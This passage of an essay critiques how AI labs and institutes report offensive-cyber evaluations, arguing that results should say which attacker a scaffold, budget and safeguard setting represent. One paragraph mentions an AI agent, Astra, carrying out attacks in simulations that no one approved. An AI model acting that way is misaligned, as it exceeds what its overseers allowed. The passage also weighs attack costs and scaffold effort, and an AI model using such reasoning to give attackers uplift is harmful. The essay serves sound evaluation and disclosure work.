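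AISI words its conclusion carefully, saying that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has gained access to the network. A real attacker would first have to get in or pay someone who already had, and a novice might never reach the point where the test begins. AISI also notes that the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems in Cooling Tower, so its failure there is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

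The token budget roughly indicates how much money the attacker has. At $25 per million tokens, the highest underground price mentioned earlier, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost $2,500. The invented criminal team has $200 per target, enough for 8 million tokens. But AISI plots completed steps against tokens used, so a reader can look up the result for a smaller budget. The budget affects the score, which was still rising at 100 million tokens.

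AISI doesn't describe the scaffold in the post, so readers can't tell whether a criminal team could build it. AISI could add a sentence to each evaluation about which attacker the scaffold represents.

OpenAI gives more detail about the scaffold. Codex is a commercial product, and the experts were not allowed to contribute knowledge or ideas, so the test contains little hidden help of the usual kind. Readers still have to guess the cost. If all 64 subagents had run on the browser for the full 41 hours, they would have used 2,624 agent-hours. At an invented price of $5 per agent-hour, the attack would cost about $13,000, more than the criminal team's whole development budget of $10,000. But the team could possibly use a working browser attack on all 100 of its victims.

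A count of messages could also miss one human contribution. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, and the experts then worked out that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released browser's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The correction doesn't seem to have needed much expertise, since an attacker would probably have discovered the difference by trying the attack on an ordinary copy of the browser, but a full statement of the attacker would still list it.

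Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI considers both well-resourced actors and smaller operations in its threat model, and asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost an attack requires. But it doesn't assign the browser result to either group, and the tests had no comparison without the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the "Critical" level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The phrase doesn't identify who has those tools, so it could cover both a beginner with a Codex subscription and a state laboratory, or only the laboratory.

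### Anthropic's system cards and the wider practice

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is helpful about model access. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic says it notes throughout which one it tested. The results for Fable are closer to what an ordinary subscriber gets, while those for Mythos show more of what the model can do. But it is unclear what safeguards Mythos has, because Anthropic describes them as more permissive in the summary and as absent in the section on evaluations. This difference could determine whether an actor statement should name a vetted customer or someone who has removed every restriction.

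Anthropic describes the people it is worried about when it discusses biological and chemical weapons. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In the summary's paragraph on hacking, Anthropic says only that the model has the strongest overall capabilities of any it has released. The difference may be because the company's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

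Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, has a more reassuring sentence in its summary, which says Anthropic sees "no indication that [the model] can develop novel offensive capabilities". Before relying on this, a reader would want to check the detailed results for which scaffold Anthropic used and how much work went into it. The sentence could mean that the model failed when used by a strong team with weeks to work, or when run in a plain agent with a few attempts. Those would be very different findings for someone worried about state attackers.

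Most companies were reporting much less than this a year ago. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight AI companies had disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found some description from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "Not Mentioned" because it found no report of elicitation, though these companies may have done some without publishing it.

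Even the three fuller entries only list techniques. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests and OpenAI reported up to 12, but none of the entries identifies an attacker who would make that many. The institute also noted that OpenAI didn't specify which tests had used custom training, scaffolding or special prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published several newer system cards since the comparison, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what any of the eight companies does today.

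### Four errors to look for

A claim about novices may not hold if the test used a custom scaffold. The warning sign is a conclusion about "lower barriers" or "anyone with a laptop" in a report whose methods mention "our agent" or "our harness". The reader can check who built the scaffold, how long it took and whether a beginner could have obtained it on the date of the test. If the evaluators built it and kept it private, the conclusion applies only to people who could build something similar.

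Evaluators can make the same mistake with task difficulty. AISI sorts its hacking challenges into levels such as "technical non-expert" and "expert", and Irregular rates tasks by the skill a human would need to do them. These labels describe the tasks, not the person using the model. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, but AISI's evaluators set up and ran the test, so the result doesn't show that a novice using Mythos could do what an expert does.

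**A downloadable agent's failure is weak evidence that a state team would fail.** The two evaluations of Astra show how much a negative result can depend on the set-up. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts saw the same model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and according to OpenAI, Irregular tested without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's agents could search the web. Irregular didn't claim that its result ruled anything out for state attackers, but someone who read only its report could easily have concluded that it did.

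A reader should therefore check how much effort the testers made before concluding that a model "could not" do a task. If the report gives no hours, no budget and no sign that the score had stopped improving, the result is not reliable evidence of what better-equipped attackers could do.

If a report doesn't name its attacker, the result may still be useful, because the reader can infer the attacker from the resources used in the test. AISI's simulated corporate attack represents someone who already has access to a poorly defended network, can pay for up to 100 million tokens per attempt and has a scaffold at least as good as AISI's. That description is incomplete, but it rules out the invented novice. If the report doesn't give the resources either, the safest assumption is that the attacker is much like the evaluation team.

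The reader should also check that the report involves a human attacker at all. A September 2026 post by AISI concerns attacks that Astra carried out in simulations and that no one had approved. How often a model does this describes the behavior of deployed agents, and should not be quoted as evidence of what criminals can do with the model.

The attacker in a report can change between the method and the conclusion. To check for this, the reader can write down who built the scaffold, who operated it and whom the conclusion is about. If these are different people, the report needs an argument that connects them. In RAND's retest, researchers ran the agent and drew a conclusion about people with no expertise. They gave some argument for the connection, but no novices took part in the test.

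The change can be harder to see when it concerns safeguards. Evaluators may remove a model's safeguards to measure its full capability and then write about "users" in the conclusion, although ordinary users have the restricted version. OpenAI handles this well in *Path to Astra*, which states next to its results on a set of recently disclosed software flaws that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access and not the default configuration. One sentence like this is enough, provided that anyone who copies the figure into a presentation copies the sentence too.

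A measurement can be accurate when the report fails these checks, so the reader can often still use it after correcting the conclusion. For example, a 60% success rate in a custom scaffold can be an excellent measure of what a criminal team could do, even if the report wrongly applies it to teenagers.

### Whether detailed statements help attackers

Criminals can learn from an actor statement. If they read that 310 hours of work raises a model from 10 solved tasks to 24, they have a reason to do that work. The field on scaffold parts could show them what to build or obtain, and a remark about which part mattered most could save a team weeks of experiments. People who object to detailed statements for these reasons are right that the information has value, especially for people who are competent but haven't yet tried to use AI for attacks.

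Evaluators can disclose the resources without the tooling, though, and several already do roughly that. OpenAI published the number of subagents and the hours for its browser test but withheld the product's name, the detailed configuration and how the attack worked. AISI published token budgets without describing its scaffold. Irregular left out technical details because the flaws Astra had found might still exist in systems people use. An attacker who reads these reports learns that an attack is feasible and roughly what resources it takes, but still has to work out how to do it.

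Most fields of an actor statement can follow the same approach. A description such as "public security programs, connected by software that took two programmers four weeks" lets a reader judge whether a criminal team could have the scaffold, without naming anything to download. The tester can report spending 45 hours working around refusals without printing the prompts that worked. For target-specific information, a score on a scale like Irregular's is enough.

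Sometimes evaluators could disclose more at no risk. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of its targets, but because the products are unnamed, readers can't tell whether an attacker could get that code. OpenAI could say whether the code is public without identifying a product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. Evaluators who withhold parts of an actor statement could do the same by saying what kind of information is missing from each field.

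This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the totals can be useful to criminals. A finding that $200 of computing breaks into 60% of a certain kind of company is close to a business plan, even with no technical content. The tester can instead publish a range, such as "under $1,000 per target", or delay the figure until the companies have had time to improve their defences. Either choice makes the claim harder for readers to check. A range of $100 to $1,000, for example, might cover both the novice and the criminal team, which would hide the distinction the statement is meant to make.

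When the public version of the actor statement has to be vague, someone outside the evaluation team should see the full version. OpenAI keeps an internal report on its safeguards that includes information potentially useful to attackers, and it has shared its unpublished scenarios for biological attacks with selected outsiders for feedback. An outside reviewer of a hacking test could inspect the scaffold, compare the log with the reported hours and say publicly whether the actor statement is accurate. The reviewer should be free to say that it isn't, and readers need to know who chose and paid the reviewer.

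If the evaluators in the invented example publish only "24 of 40", without saying which attacker the scaffold stands for, a company deciding whether to require identity checks may take it as a result about novices, and a hospital group may read it as what criminals have gained from the model. The omission would probably hurt these two readers more than it would hurt criminals, because skilled attackers can build a scaffold and find out how much it helps.
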